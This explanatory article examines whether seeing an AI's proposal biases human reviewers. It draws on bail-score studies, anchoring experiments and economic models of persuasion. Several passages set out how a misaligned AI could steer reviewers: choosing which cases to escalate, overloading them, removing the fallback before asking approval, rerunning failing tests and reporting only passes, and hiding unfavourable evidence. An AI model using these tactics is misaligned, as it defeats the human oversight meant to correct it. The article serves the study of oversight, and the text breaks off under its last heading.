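# Does showing reviewers an AI's proposal bias or manipulate their approval decisions?

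## What it means to review an AI's proposal

Organisations that use AI for important decisions often leave the final say to a person. Software scores a defendant, a lender's model recommends refusing a loan, or a coding agent asks permission to delete files, and a person then says yes or no. This arrangement is commonly called "human in the loop", and regulators rely on it. The European Union's AI Act mandates effective human oversight, including the ability to override a system's output (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, 2026). But the person usually answers after seeing the AI's suggestion. Researchers in psychology, economics, law, medicine and AI safety have studied whether seeing it biases the answer, and whether an AI could use that bias to get its proposals approved.

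### A judge on the telephone

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) describes how Kentucky judges set bail in late 2011. Within 24 hours of an arrest, a court officer phoned a judge and described the defendant, the alleged offence and the defendant's risk level. The level came from a checklist of twelve yes-or-no questions, which the state's pretrial agency had fitted to its own records to predict who would miss court or be arrested again. A pending case added 7 points, for example, and a prior felony conviction added 1. A total of up to 5 points meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. The judge heard the level but not the total. Under a law in effect since June 2011, the level came with a recommendation that defendants at low or moderate risk not be required to post money bail. The judge decided within a few minutes, and could reject the recommendation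 by giving the officer a brief reason, such as "flight risk".

The checklist is far simpler than a modern AI system, but the judge is in the same position as anyone who reviews an AI's output. The officer read out the *proposal*, which is whatever the machine gives a person to decide on, such as a score, a diagnosis, a plan or an action. The judge is the *reviewer*, the person with the power to approve, change or reject the proposal. "Flight risk" is an *override*, a decision that differs from the proposal.

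*Escalation* means passing a case from an automated process to a person, and Kentucky now does this too. According to *Kentucky Pretrial Services Overview* (Darcy, 2026), staff must check every defendant against fixed criteria, and they release eligible low- and moderate-risk people charged with non-violent, non-sexual misdemeanours without calling a judge. Everyone else goes to a judge, who sees the risk scores and a recommendation. Judges therefore get a different mix of cases than they did in 2011, and this alone could change how often they agree with the scores.

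### Reasons for saying yes

Suppose the judge hears "moderate risk" and that the law recommends no money bail, then orders no money bail. The court's record looks the same however the judge reached that decision.

A judge who was leaning towards bail and changes course on hearing the risk level may simply have learned something, since the risk level summarizes a great many past cases. Using that information is sensible even though the judge will sometimes be wrong. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) gives the example of a person who is right 60% of the time and has an AI adviser that is right 99.999% of the time. When unsure, that person ought to defer to the AI, and deferring is still the correct decision in the one case in 100,000 that the AI gets wrong. The paper also describes two loan applications with identical recorded details and identical advice from the AI, where one borrower repays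 and the other defaults. It would be odd to judge the loan officer's reliance on that advice differently in the two cases.

Anchoring is the pull of a value or answer seen first on a later judgement, beyond what its information warrants. The classic demonstration is by the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*. They spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects to get a number between 0 and 100, asked whether some quantity (the percentage of African countries in the United Nations, say) was higher or lower than that number, and then asked for an estimate. The group that got 10 gave a median estimate of 25. The group that got 65 gave 45. So the starting numbers were 55 apart and the answers 20 apart, which means that over a third of a meaningless difference survived into people's considered estimates. Paying them for accuracy did not reduce the effect.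 Tversky and Kahneman's explanation was that people start from the value in front of them, adjust, and stop too soon. (Other researchers later got a similar effect from judges, using dice.)

They also found anchoring when no outside number was given. High school students had five seconds to estimate 8×7×6×5×4×3×2×1 or the same product in ascending order, and those who started with the larger factors gave higher estimates. A person's own partial answer also acts as an anchor, which complicates the obvious remedy of making reviewers commit to their own answer before they see a machine's proposal.

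People show automation bias when they use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", according to a definition by Mosier and colleagues quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring. Because they rely on the cues instead of checking for themselves, they make commission errors, where they follow a wrong instruction, and omission errors, where they miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* describes how the US Army's Patriot missile system fired on a British and an American aircraft in 2003, killing three aircrew. The operators had accepted the system's threat classification although they had seen that some of its displays were wrong.

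An anchored reviewer may work hard and still end up too close to the value they started from. In an omission error, the reviewer misses a problem that the AI didn't flag, so there is often nothing to anchor on. This difference matters when choosing a remedy. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce anchoring in the wheel-of-fortune experiment, but it might well help with a reviewer who isn't checking.

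### What an approval rate leaves out

If a system is right 99 times in 100, a flawless reviewer approves 99% of its proposals, and someone who approves everything without reading approves 100%. These rates are hard to tell apart, and neither is evidence of sensible use, anchoring or automation bias, because the proposals may simply be right. Some agreement is also coincidence. Before Kentucky judges received any recommendations, they already set no money bail in 32% of cases, and many of those decisions would have counted as agreement a few months later. The approval logs of AI agents are ambiguous in the same way, even if we suspect that users approve out of fatigue.

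A low approval rate also does not prove that the review is good. *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, summarises a bail study in which judges overrode the algorithm for 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing and 54% of those it recommended detaining. Yet 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm.

### Putting numbers on the pull

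For decisions that come as a number, the usual measure is *weight of advice*, which Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, trace to work by Harvey and Fischer in 1997:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

A judge who has 24 months in mind, sees a proposal of 36 and settles on 30 has moved 6 of the 12 months between the two, so the weight is 0.5. Staying at 24 gives a weight of 0, and adopting 36 gives a weight of 1. A judge who reacts against the proposal and drops to 21 has a weight of −0.25, and one who overshoots to 39 has a weight of 1.25. If the judge already had 36 in mind, the distance to the proposal is zero and the weight is undefined.

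Rosbach and colleagues cite 0.5 as a rough benchmark for a good score when the advice is well-meant and was formed independently of the reviewer's own estimate. They report that people typically manage about 0.3, which means they usually give advice too little weight. The right weight also depends on who is more accurate, which the formula leaves out. In their own experiment, 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, once alone and again at least two weeks later with an AI's figure in view. The AI's figure weighed nearly as much in the final answer as the expert's own first estimate, and Rosbach and colleagues call this anchoring. The wheel of fortune was convincing evidence of anchoring because everyone knew its number carried no information. The pathology result may be anchoring too, but near-equal weighting also roughly matches their benchmark for using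 advice well.

The measured influence of advice can depend as much on the calculation as on people's behaviour. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which people revised forecasts after advice from a company's AI or a personal one. The weight on advice is the fraction of the gap between forecast and advice that a person closes. Averaged person by person, the weights were 0.38 for the company's AI and 0.41 for the personal one. A pooled regression, in which cases with a larger gap count for more, gave 0.65 and 0.55. The order reverses, but the uncertainty ranges on the pooled figures overlap so much that the order may mean nothing. The two methods can give very different results even for one person. If a reviewer ignores advice 2 units away and moves 16 units towards advice 20 units away, the plain average is 0.4 and the pooled figure is 0.79.

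Many reviews end in a yes or a no, and there the measures come from counting. Take 100 proposals, of which 90 are right:

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal is right (90) | 88 | 2 (under-reliance) |
| Proposal is wrong (10) | 7 (over-reliance) | 3 (caught) |

This reviewer's approval rate is 95%, while a perfect reviewer would have approved 90 of the 100 proposals. The *catch rate*, the share of wrong proposals that the reviewer rejects or corrects, is 3 in 10. *Over-reliance*, the share of wrong proposals accepted, is 7 in 10, and *under-reliance*, the share of right proposals rejected, is 2 in 90.

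Even the catch rate doesn't separate mistakes the proposal caused from mistakes the reviewer would have made anyway. If the reviewer would have made the same mistake alone in four of those seven bad approvals, the proposal didn't change the outcome in those four. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that the field has no agreed way to handle such cases. An older convention counts them as over-reliance, and a newer one leaves them out. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) follows the newer convention because reliance can't be inferred when the person and the AI agreed to begin with. The strictest count includes only cases where a reviewer had the right answer and gave it up for a wrong one from the AI. Among the pathologists, that happened at a rate of about 7%.

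A reviewer can also follow the AI exactly as often as they should and still do badly. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance as the probability of siding with the AI when it and the person differ. It separates two kinds of loss, one from siding with the AI too often or too rarely and the other from siding with it in the wrong cases. Suppose a reviewer and an AI disagree in 100 cases, the AI is right in 70 and the reviewer in 30, and the files contain enough information to tell which is which. Ideally, the reviewer would side with the AI 70 times. A reviewer who picks those 70 cases at random can expect 58 correct decisions, fewer than the 70 they would get by always siding with the AI.

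### Influence, error and steering

Three questions need separate answers. Does seeing the proposal change reviewers' decisions? Does it change them when the proposal is wrong? Can a proposer with its own aims exploit this influence?

An AI's influence on reviewers is not a fault in itself. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment with software that warns of prescribing mistakes, in which correct alerts cut errors by 58.8% and incorrect alerts raised them by 86.6%. Both effects came from people's willingness to follow the software. If all errors matter equally, the software would have to be wrong in about four out of ten cases before users were better off without it. We can therefore conclude very little from a finding that people follow an AI until we know how often, and where, the AI is wrong.

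*Steering* means moving outcomes towards what the proposer favours and away from what the reviewer would choose if well informed. It does not require any false statement. About 90% of Kentucky defendants scored low or moderate, so the new law recommended no money bail for nearly everyone, whereas judges had been granting no money bail to about a third. Albright calculates that a recommendation in line with existing practice would have covered only scores below 4, but the legislature set the cutoff at 14. A cutoff of 2 would have pushed judges to be harsher than they were. Moving the cutoff changes the recommendations but not the scores, so it creates no wrong prediction for a judge to catch.

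People could disagree about whether Kentucky's law amounts to steering. The legislature acted in public, and its supporters could say that a well-informed judge would have set bail less often anyway. The safety worry is that a *misaligned model*, an AI that pursues something other than what its developers and users intend, could quietly steer reviewers by choosing the threshold, the wording or the cases it brings forward, even though each proposal might pass inspection.

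### What a study can show

To tell whether a proposal changed a decision, we need to know what the reviewer would have decided without it, and ordinary records don't contain that. Reviewers occasionally volunteer this information. ProPublica, a news organisation, described the case of Paul Zilly, who had stolen a lawnmower and some tools in Wisconsin. The prosecution and defence had agreed on a year in jail, but the judge saw a high risk score from a commercial tool called COMPAS, rejected the deal and imposed two years in prison. He later cut the sentence to 18 months, saying he would probably have given that without COMPAS. By his account the score added six months, but a judge's memory of his own reasoning, given at an appeals hearing, is not strong evidence. Correlations are even weaker evidence. In Broward County, Florida, people with higher scores spent slightly longer in jail before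 trial, but ProPublica notes that they may also have been poorer and less able to pay bail.

Experimenters avoid the problem by giving different people the same invented case with different proposals, or with none. Natural experiments come close to this with real stakes. Kentucky, for example, kept its scores and added recommendations on a known date for only some risk levels.

Wrong decisions are harder to identify outside the laboratory. Researchers who test doctors can plant a false diagnosis and count how many catch it. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that court and lending records show mistakes only after lenient decisions. A released defendant may fail to appear in court, but nobody learns whether a jailed defendant would have appeared. Logs of what people let AI agents do are of little use for identifying mistakes until someone has marked which actions were wrong.

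The experiments may not reflect how most reviewers work. Of the 22 that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay people or crowd workers, and 20 had participants answer alone before they saw the AI's advice. Researchers need that first answer to calculate the weight of advice, but most working reviewers get the case and the proposal together, as the Kentucky judge did in one call. Answering first is also a proposed safeguard, *independent-first review*, so it may have reduced the influence that most of these experiments were measuring.

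Very little of this evidence bears on exploitation, since a checklist has no aims. The closest experiments use *consultancy*, in which an AI or a person argues to a judge for an assigned or chosen answer that may be wrong. Economic theory can establish whether a reviewer who reasons without error could still be steered, which no experiment with fallible people can do. If so, eliminating anchoring and automation bias would not be enough to prevent this.

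## Theory: how a proposal can move a careful reviewer

A reviewer who never anchors and always checks as much as is worthwhile can still approve things they would have rejected with better information. Three economic models, all older than today's AI systems, show how this can happen even when the reviewer reasons correctly and knows what the proposer wants.

### Approving what you can't check

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) separates *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over decisions. In its model, a boss and a subordinate face several projects that look identical until someone investigates them. At least one would be a disaster, so a boss who has learned nothing won't pick one at random.

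The boss earns a profit of B if her favourite project goes ahead, αB on average if the subordinate's favourite goes ahead, and 0 if nothing does. Here α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how closely their aims match. The boss can always overrule the subordinate, and she does so when her own investigation has succeeded. When it hasn't, she "optimally rubber-stamps" the subordinate's proposal, as Aghion and Tirole put it, because she expects αB from approving it and 0 from doing nothing.

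Suppose the boss's investigations succeed 20% of the time and the subordinate's 90%, and α is 0.6. The boss chooses herself in 20% of cases. The subordinate's favourite goes ahead in another 72% (0.8 × 0.9), and in the remaining 8% neither knows enough to act. Before the cost of investigating, her expected profit is 0.2B + 0.72 × 0.6B, about 0.63B. If she refused everything she hadn't checked, she would earn only 0.2B. So she is right to approve the subordinate's proposals, even though this gives the subordinate control of most decisions.

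The boss loses more control when she supervises many subordinates, because she investigates each one less. Urgency also reduces her control, because the sooner a project loses its value, the more likely she is to approve it without having learned anything about it.

All of this assumes that the subordinate's favourite project is, on average, better for the boss than doing nothing. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole consider the case where one of the projects would harm her. If the subordinate can prove what each project would do, the boss can still use her authority by withholding approval until she sees evidence that rules out the harmful project.

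### Take it or leave it

Even a reviewer who knows everything the proposer knows can lose out if the proposer alone writes the options. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models local referendums in which officials propose a budget and voters can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, a fallback takes effect, such as last year's budget or no budget at all. The officials want to spend as much as they can.

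Suppose a single voter's ideal budget is 40 and she dislikes overspending and underspending equally. If rejection leaves a budget of 20, a budget of 60 is just as far from her ideal, so she will accept any increase up to 60, and the officials propose 60. If rejection leaves 0, she will accept anything up to 80, and they propose 80. The worse fallback leads to a bigger budget and a worse result for her, although she votes correctly both times. If the fallback is 40 or more, she will reject any increase.

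Romer and Rosenthal suggested looking for this effect in Oregon, where a school district's fallback budget depended on a base figure from 1916 that grew by 6% a year. They predicted that, other things being equal, districts with a small base would spend more than districts with a large one. They also warned that "zero-base" budgeting, a plan to review US federal programmes from scratch every five years, might raise spending on any programme that legislators couldn't bear to lose. They didn't test either prediction in their 1978 paper.

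### A judge who knows she is being persuaded

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, imagine a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and she considers both kinds of mistake equally bad. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides how to investigate, for instance which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run. The judge knows his choices, and he must report the result honestly.

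With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone, because each defendant is probably innocent. The prosecutor's best investigation incriminates every guilty defendant and also 3 in 7 of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, that makes 30 guilty people and 30 innocent people. The judge knows that an incriminated defendant is guilty with a probability of exactly one half, so convicting is as good as acquitting, and the model assumes that she convicts. (Little depends on the tie, because the prosecutor could incriminate slightly fewer innocent people and give her a clear reason to convict.)

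| Investigation | Convictions per 100 defendants | Correct decisions per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 70 |
| The prosecutor's best | 60 | 70 |
| One that always reveals the truth | 30 | 100 |

The judge is right 70% of the time with or without the prosecutor's investigation, so she can't do better by ignoring the evidence. Without the investigation she frees 30 guilty people, and with it she convicts 30 innocent ones. Without telling any lies, the prosecutor has steered her in the full sense, because she convicts 60 people when a well-informed judge would convict 30.

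A stricter standard of proof limits the harm the prosecutor can do. If the judge thought convicting an innocent person was nine times worse than freeing a guilty one, she would need to be 90% sure of guilt, and the prosecutor could get only about 33 convictions.

*Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) replaces the prosecutor with a misaligned AI. A person answers a list of yes-or-no questions and wants to get as many right as possible. The AI knows all the answers and wants the person to say yes as often as possible. If the answers are statistically independent, the AI's best strategy leaves the person with the same expected score as background knowledge alone. If the answers are related, the person may score higher, because a hint about one question can reveal something about another. But the expected gain is at most half the gap between the person's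 expected score alone and a perfect score. Someone who would expect 60 out of 100 alone can expect at most 80 with the AI's help.

### Which cases, which options, which evidence

None of these papers is about escalation, so applying them to it is an inference. But an AI system that escalates cases may control several of the things that gave the subordinate, the officials and the prosecutor their power.

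One way an AI can sway a careful reviewer is by choosing which cases the reviewer sees. Suppose an AI handles 1,000 refund requests and must send 100 of them to a person. In 60 of the 1,000, it favours an outcome the person would reject. A random sample of 100 would include about 6 of those 60, but if the AI picks the sample, it can leave out all 60. The reviewer then approves 100 good proposals and has a reason to trust the system.

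Sending too many cases could also work, since in Aghion and Tirole's model an overloaded boss investigates each one less. Sending cases late could work too. Aghion and Tirole raise the possibility that a subordinate with an unwelcome project might hold it back to reduce the chance that the boss overrules it, although the delay could make her suspicious.

In Romer and Rosenthal's model the law sets the fallback, but an AI agent may be able to change it. If a coding agent takes the old database offline before asking permission to install a new one, a user who refuses is left without a database. This is like moving the budget example's fallback from 20 to 0, which lets the proposer ask for 80 instead of 60. A longer menu offers limited protection if the proposer wrote all of it. A reviewer whose ideal is 40, choosing between 55, 60 and 65, will take 55.

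The proposer may choose the evidence too. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) treats an algorithm's choice of which features of a case to show a person as a form of Bayesian persuasion, and distinguishes naive from sophisticated readers. Suppose a loan file mentions the applicant's salary but leaves out a missed payment. A naive reader will take the file at face value and think too well of the applicant, while a sophisticated reader who knows how the algorithm picks its facts can allow for what is missing.

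A proposer can also make checking harder. Aghion and Tirole find that a well-informed subordinate whose aims differ enough from the boss's is better off withholding information that would help the boss investigate.

### Private tests and tampered reports

Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor publicly commits to an investigation and can't hide the result. They argue that this is sometimes realistic. For example, US prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused, and major medical journals consider only clinical trials that researchers registered in advance.

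It is less clear whether an AI makes this kind of commitment. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) treats a deployed language model's fixed weights as a commitment because they determine how it will continue any conversation. In the paper's main theoretical model, however, the user also knows the rule each AI follows, which a real user rarely does.

The proposer may not need to commit to a test in public. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2025) studies a seller who runs tests in private and shows the buyer only the results it likes. In the paper's example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad. The buyer gains 1 by adopting a good product and loses 3 by adopting a bad one, so it adopts only if it is at least 75% sure the product is good. A seller who committed to a test in public could get the buyer to adopt two-thirds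 of the time.

Now suppose the buyer doesn't know how many tests the seller was able to run. Half the time it is one, a quarter of the time two, an eighth of the time three, and so on. Good products pass every test, and bad ones pass each test with a probability of 20%. The seller runs as many tests as it can and shows the buyer one pass if it gets any. A bad product will produce at least one pass a third of the time, so a buyer who knows all this and sees a pass is exactly 75% sure the product is good, and adopts it. The seller makes a sale two-thirds of the time, the same as with a public commitment. A buyer who assumed the seller had run only one test would be 83% sure, which is too confident.

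A coding agent that reruns an unreliable test until it passes, and then reports the pass, would be using much the same method. The result requires that the seller can always run at least one test and can't fake the outcome. Arieli and Stewart also mention a similar model by other economists that defines equilibrium more strictly, in which the seller sometimes does worse than with full commitment.

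A proposer that can fake results may have to reveal more to be believed. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) gives an example in which a head of state wants a firm to invest as much as possible, and commissions a central bank report on an economy that is equally likely to be good or bad. The firm can invest 0, 1 or 2.

- If the bank is certain to be independent, the leader commissions a vague report. Average investment is 1.5, and the firm's expected profit is 1/4, the same as with no report.
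- If there is a one-in-three chance that the leader secretly dictates the message, a vague report no longer persuades the firm to invest 2. The leader has to commission a report that reveals the truth whenever nobody interferes with it. Average investment falls to 4/3 and the firm's expected profit rises to 1/3.
- If the chance of interference is any higher, even that report can't persuade the firm to invest 2. The leader gives up on informing the firm, which invests 1 and is back to an expected profit of 1/4.

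So a reviewer can benefit from some doubt about the proposer but be worse off with more. Unlike the firm in this example, someone reviewing an AI's proposals doesn't know the exact odds of interference.

### Trusting a misaligned model

In all the examples so far, the reviewer does at least as well on average as they would by ignoring the proposer. Kamenica and Gentzkow conclude that if persuasion systematically harms people in the real world, this suggests that those people aren't fully rational. But a reviewer who is wrong about the proposer's aims can also do worse on average than if they had ignored the proposer, even if the mistake was reasonable.

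A judge who believes that the prosecutor shares her aims and incriminates only guilty people will convict everyone he incriminates. If he incriminates all 100 defendants, she will be right only 30 times, but she would probably notice that something was wrong, since she expects about 30 to be guilty. A prosecutor who cared about *which* people she convicted could avoid raising her suspicion by incriminating 30 innocent defendants and clearing all 30 guilty ones. The conviction rate would look normal, but she would be right only 40 times in 100, compared with the 70 she could get by ignoring him.

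A reviewer can have good evidence that a model shares their aims when it is in fact misaligned. Deferring to the model may then be sensible and still turn out badly, as with the AI adviser that is right 99.999% of the time.

Trust also reduces the incentive to check. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the boss's gain from learning the facts is (1 − αe)B, where α is the chance that the subordinate's preferred project is also the boss's, e is the chance that the subordinate is informed, and B is the boss's payoff from their own preferred project. If e is 0.9, a boss who believes that α is 0.95 expects to gain 0.145B, while one who believes that α is 0.2 expects to gain 0.82B, more than five times as much. A reviewer would therefore see little point in closely checking a misaligned model that appears aligned.

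The limits in the budget example can also move if the voter isn't sure what her ideal is. If she trusts the officials and takes a request for 90 as a sign that the schools need 90, she will approve it.

### Amendments, defaults, rivals and outside evidence

A right to amend removes the officials' advantage in Romer and Rosenthal's model, because the voter can cross out 60 and write 40, but only if she knows that she wants 40. Aghion and Tirole's uninformed boss is free to choose a different project but doesn't, because her choice might turn out worse. Amendment therefore helps most when the proposer's power comes from writing the options, and much less when it comes from knowing more.

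A better fallback also helps. Romer and Rosenthal recommend a non-zero fallback for important areas of public spending. For a coding agent, the equivalent might be a rule to keep the old system working until the user approves the new one.

Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, show that a good fallback may not be enough if the proposer can keep making proposals. In their model a legislature votes on a series of proposals, and each one that passes becomes the new fallback. Under conditions that hold in many settings, including the division of a budget, the proposer ends up with her favourite outcome whatever the fallback was at the start. To see how this could happen, take three voters who have 30 each and a proposer who has nothing:

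| | Voter A | Voter B | Voter C | Proposer | Who gains and votes yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 | |
| Proposal 1 | 31 | 31 | 0 | 28 | A and B |
| Proposal 2 | 32 | 0 | 1 | 57 | A and C |
| Proposal 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 87 | B and C |

These voters look only one step ahead, but Ali and colleagues prove their result for sophisticated voters, who anticipate later proposals. The trick depends on changing majorities, so it wouldn't work on a single reviewer with stable aims, who can refuse any change for the worse. It might work on an organisation in which different people approve different steps of an AI agent's plan.

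In Romer and Rosenthal's model, rival proposals restore the voter's power because she can hold out for a better offer. Collina and colleagues prove a similar result for AI advisers. In their example, a doctor consults several AI models, each made by a drug company. Each model's objective rewards effective treatment, plus a bonus for prescribing its own company's drug. Every drug has one manufacturer, so if all the companies take part, averaging the models' objectives cancels out the bonuses. Under this kind of condition, and some assumptions about the models' information, competing models can serve the doctor as well as a single aligned model would.

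The condition is that some weighted mixture of the models' aims comes close to the user's. To test it, Collina and colleagues reworded one prompt up to 100 times to produce slightly different AI judges of ethical scenarios. The best mixture matched the original prompt's judgements substantially better than any individual judge did. That is encouraging if models err in different directions, but no mixture will remove a flaw they all share, perhaps because their developers used similar training data. Experiments with rival AI advocates have tested whether people benefit from such competition in practice.

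The reviewer can also look for evidence that the proposer doesn't control. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that even a little extra information would help the judge when she sees an incriminating result, because that result leaves her undecided. Suppose she has an independent test that is right 80% of the time. If the prosecutor doesn't expect it, she can use it on the 60 people he incriminates and decide 48 of those cases correctly. With the 40 people she rightly acquits, that makes 88 correct decisions out of 100.

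If the prosecutor knows about the test in advance, he will design his investigation around it. Using Kamenica and Gentzkow's method, he can then get at most about 43 convictions, and the judge makes 80 correct decisions, the same number she would have made with her own test and no prosecutor. The test therefore helps the judge even when he expects it, but it helps her more when he doesn't.

These remedies all assume that the reviewer wants the right outcome. *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (2024) studies an organisation that designs an algorithm for human decision-makers who may have different aims, such as a judge who follows a recommendation mainly to avoid criticism. Unless their aims match the organisation's perfectly, or the available signals reveal the truth, a blanket rule that keeps a human in the loop makes decisions worse for some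 of the people affected.

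## Experiments with hypothetical sentencing, bail and loan cases

*Playing dice with criminal sentences* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2006) showed that legal professionals sentencing invented defendants were influenced by a number they knew came from a pair of dice. The reviewers in economic models would ignore such a number because they reason without error. Later experimenters replaced the dice with risk scores from an algorithm, which are closer to what a reviewer of AI proposals sees.

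### Sentencing by dice

*Blind or Biased?* (Englich, 2006) describes an experiment in which practising judges and prosecutors, with an average of 13 years' experience, read a file about a woman caught stealing from a supermarket for the twelfth time, along with the relevant passages of the penal code. They then saw a prosecutor's demand for either three or nine months on probation. The instructions said that the number was random. Participants marked the demand as too low, too high or just right, and then gave their own sentence. Those who had seen the nine-month demand gave longer sentences.

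Some of them might have doubted that the number was really random, so in the other experiment the participants produced it themselves. Junior lawyers threw dice, which the researchers had loaded to give a three or a nine, and wrote the result on their own questionnaire as the prosecutor's demand. Those who rolled a three gave an average sentence of about five months, and those who rolled a nine gave about eight. Yet 79% of the participants said the number was not relevant to their decision. (People often retell this as an experiment on judges, but the judges were in the first group and never touched the dice.)

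The law gave judges enough discretion that a stray number could influence their sentences. Experienced judges given the same shoplifting file chose outcomes ranging from acquittal to 15 months. Englich reports that, in this line of research, experienced judges were as biased by the number as junior lawyers and differed only in being more certain of their sentences.

A further experiment by Englich and colleagues suggests why people follow a number they have dismissed. Incriminating arguments came to mind more readily for participants who had seen a high demand than for those who had seen a low one. Tversky and Kahneman had instead proposed that people adjust too little from the number. If the number changes which facts come to mind, a reviewer could write an honest justification for a decision and still not notice the number's influence, because the reasons would be real.

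### How strong the effect is

The dice experiments were small. *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, 2021) reports their results as Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. The effect was 0.80 for the dice, with 52 people, and 0.71 for the number that the instructions described as random, with 39 people. The uncertainty range around the second figure runs from almost zero to about twice the estimate.

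Bystranowski and colleagues pooled 29 studies of prison terms, damages and other numerical legal decisions, with 8,549 participants, about a quarter of them legal professionals or law students. The decisions of people who saw a number differed from those of people who saw none by 0.58 standard deviations (Cohen's d). The difference between people who saw a high number and people who saw a low one was 0.91. Journals tend to publish striking results, so the researchers estimated how many weaker ones were missing and adjusted for them, which reduced the differences to 0.40 and 0.62. At 0.62, the average person in the high-number group would give a longer sentence than roughly 73% of the low-number group.

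Bystranowski and colleagues warn that this kind of correction works badly when the true effect varies between studies, and here it varies a lot. Experiments with experienced international arbitrators produced an effect size of d = 1.75 in one case and 0.03 in another.

Professionals anchored slightly less than lay people in the pooled data, at 0.49 against 0.64 in the studies with a control group, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Similarly, in a 1987 experiment on house prices, raising the listing price in a brochure moved estate agents' valuations by 41% of the increase and business students' valuations by 48%.

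It is less clear how much the number's relevance matters. In the studies with a control group, irrelevant numbers had nearly as much effect as relevant ones (0.52 against 0.59), which suggests that the effect has little to do with the information a number carries. However, Imhoff and Nickolaus (2021), in *Combined Anchoring*, cite a 2015 experiment by Glöckner and Englich as showing that clearly irrelevant numbers had no effect. Bystranowski and colleagues, by contrast, calculate a d of 0.74 for the irrelevant numbers in one of the 2015 paper's experiments. That experiment had 44 participants, which is too few to settle the question.

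Another possible weakness is that participants had to say before sentencing whether the demand was too high or too low, which real judges don't have to do. Imhoff and Nickolaus point to a 2005 experiment by Englich in which the effect disappeared without this question. In the pooled control-group studies, however, the effect was nearly the same with the question (0.59) as without it (0.58). The question may not matter much for AI oversight, because someone who has to approve or reject a proposed number is already comparing it with something.

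Anchoring in general has replicated unusually well. Imhoff and Nickolaus note that when a large project repeated some classic anchoring experiments, the effects were two to three times larger than in the originals. One variant, anchoring on numbers flashed too quickly to notice, has failed to replicate. FORRT's *Subliminal anchoring*, an entry in a database of replications, records two large, preregistered attempts that found no sign of it. That failure has little bearing on reviewers, because they can see the proposal.

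### When two sides each name a number

Judges normally hear a demand from the defence as well. Imhoff and Nickolaus gave 475 German law students a manslaughter file with police, medical and witness reports, and varied both demands and their order. They did not ask anyone to judge the demands first. All figures below are in months.

| Prosecution demand | Defence demand | Average sentence, prosecution first | Average sentence, defence first |
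|---|---|---|---|
| 105 | 75 | 89 | 88 |
| 153 | 75 | 103 | 103 |
| 153 | 27 | 85 | 86 |

Raising the prosecution's demand by 48 months added 13 to 15 months to the average sentence. Lowering the defence's demand by 48 months shortened the average sentence by 17 or 18 months. The order of the two demands made no difference, which counts against the idea that whoever speaks first has an advantage.

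A rival proposal therefore cancelled out an extreme one on average, but individual sentences varied more when the two demands were further apart. When the prosecution spoke first, the standard deviation of the sentences was 14 months for demands 30 months apart and 31 months for demands 126 months apart. Apparently some students moved towards one side's number and some towards the other's, instead of settling in the middle. A defendant's sentence would then depend more on who was judging.

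These demands, unlike a dice roll, came from lawyers who might know what sentence such a crime deserves. Imhoff and Nickolaus accept that it may therefore have been sensible for their students to treat the demands as evidence.

### Real scores and altered scores

Two online experiments examined COMPAS, the commercial tool whose score influenced Paul Zilly's sentence in Wisconsin. In the first, 225 American crowd workers (people who do small paid tasks online) saw short profiles of 40 real defendants from Broward County and predicted whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. A third of the workers saw only the profile, a third also saw the COMPAS score, and a third saw the score with a warning about possible racial bias. Workers earned a bonus if they got more than 65% right.

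Seeing the COMPAS score did not improve workers' accuracy. Workers were right 54.2% of the time without the score, 51.0% with it, and 53.5% with both the score and the warning, and these differences were small enough to be due to chance. COMPAS alone was right 65.0% of the time.

The score may still have influenced the workers. The experiment compared accuracy, which can stay the same while many individual answers change, some for the better and some for the worse. The second experiment tested influence directly. For the same defendants, the researchers lowered each score by up to 3 points for one group of participants and raised it by up to 3 points for another, on a scale that ended at 10. Participants then gave their own risk ratings, which averaged 3.88 in the group shown lowered scores and 5.96 in the group shown raised scores.

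The two groups saw scores at most 6 points apart, and their ratings differed by about 2 points. So at least a third of the difference the researchers introduced carried over into people's own ratings.

The researchers called this anchoring, and part of it may be. But the participants had no way of knowing that anyone had altered the scores, and COMPAS was more accurate than people like them, so it was reasonable to give its score some weight. The experiment is better evidence that whoever controls a score can shift reviewers' judgements without giving them any reason to object.

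### More weight than their own judgement, and still too little

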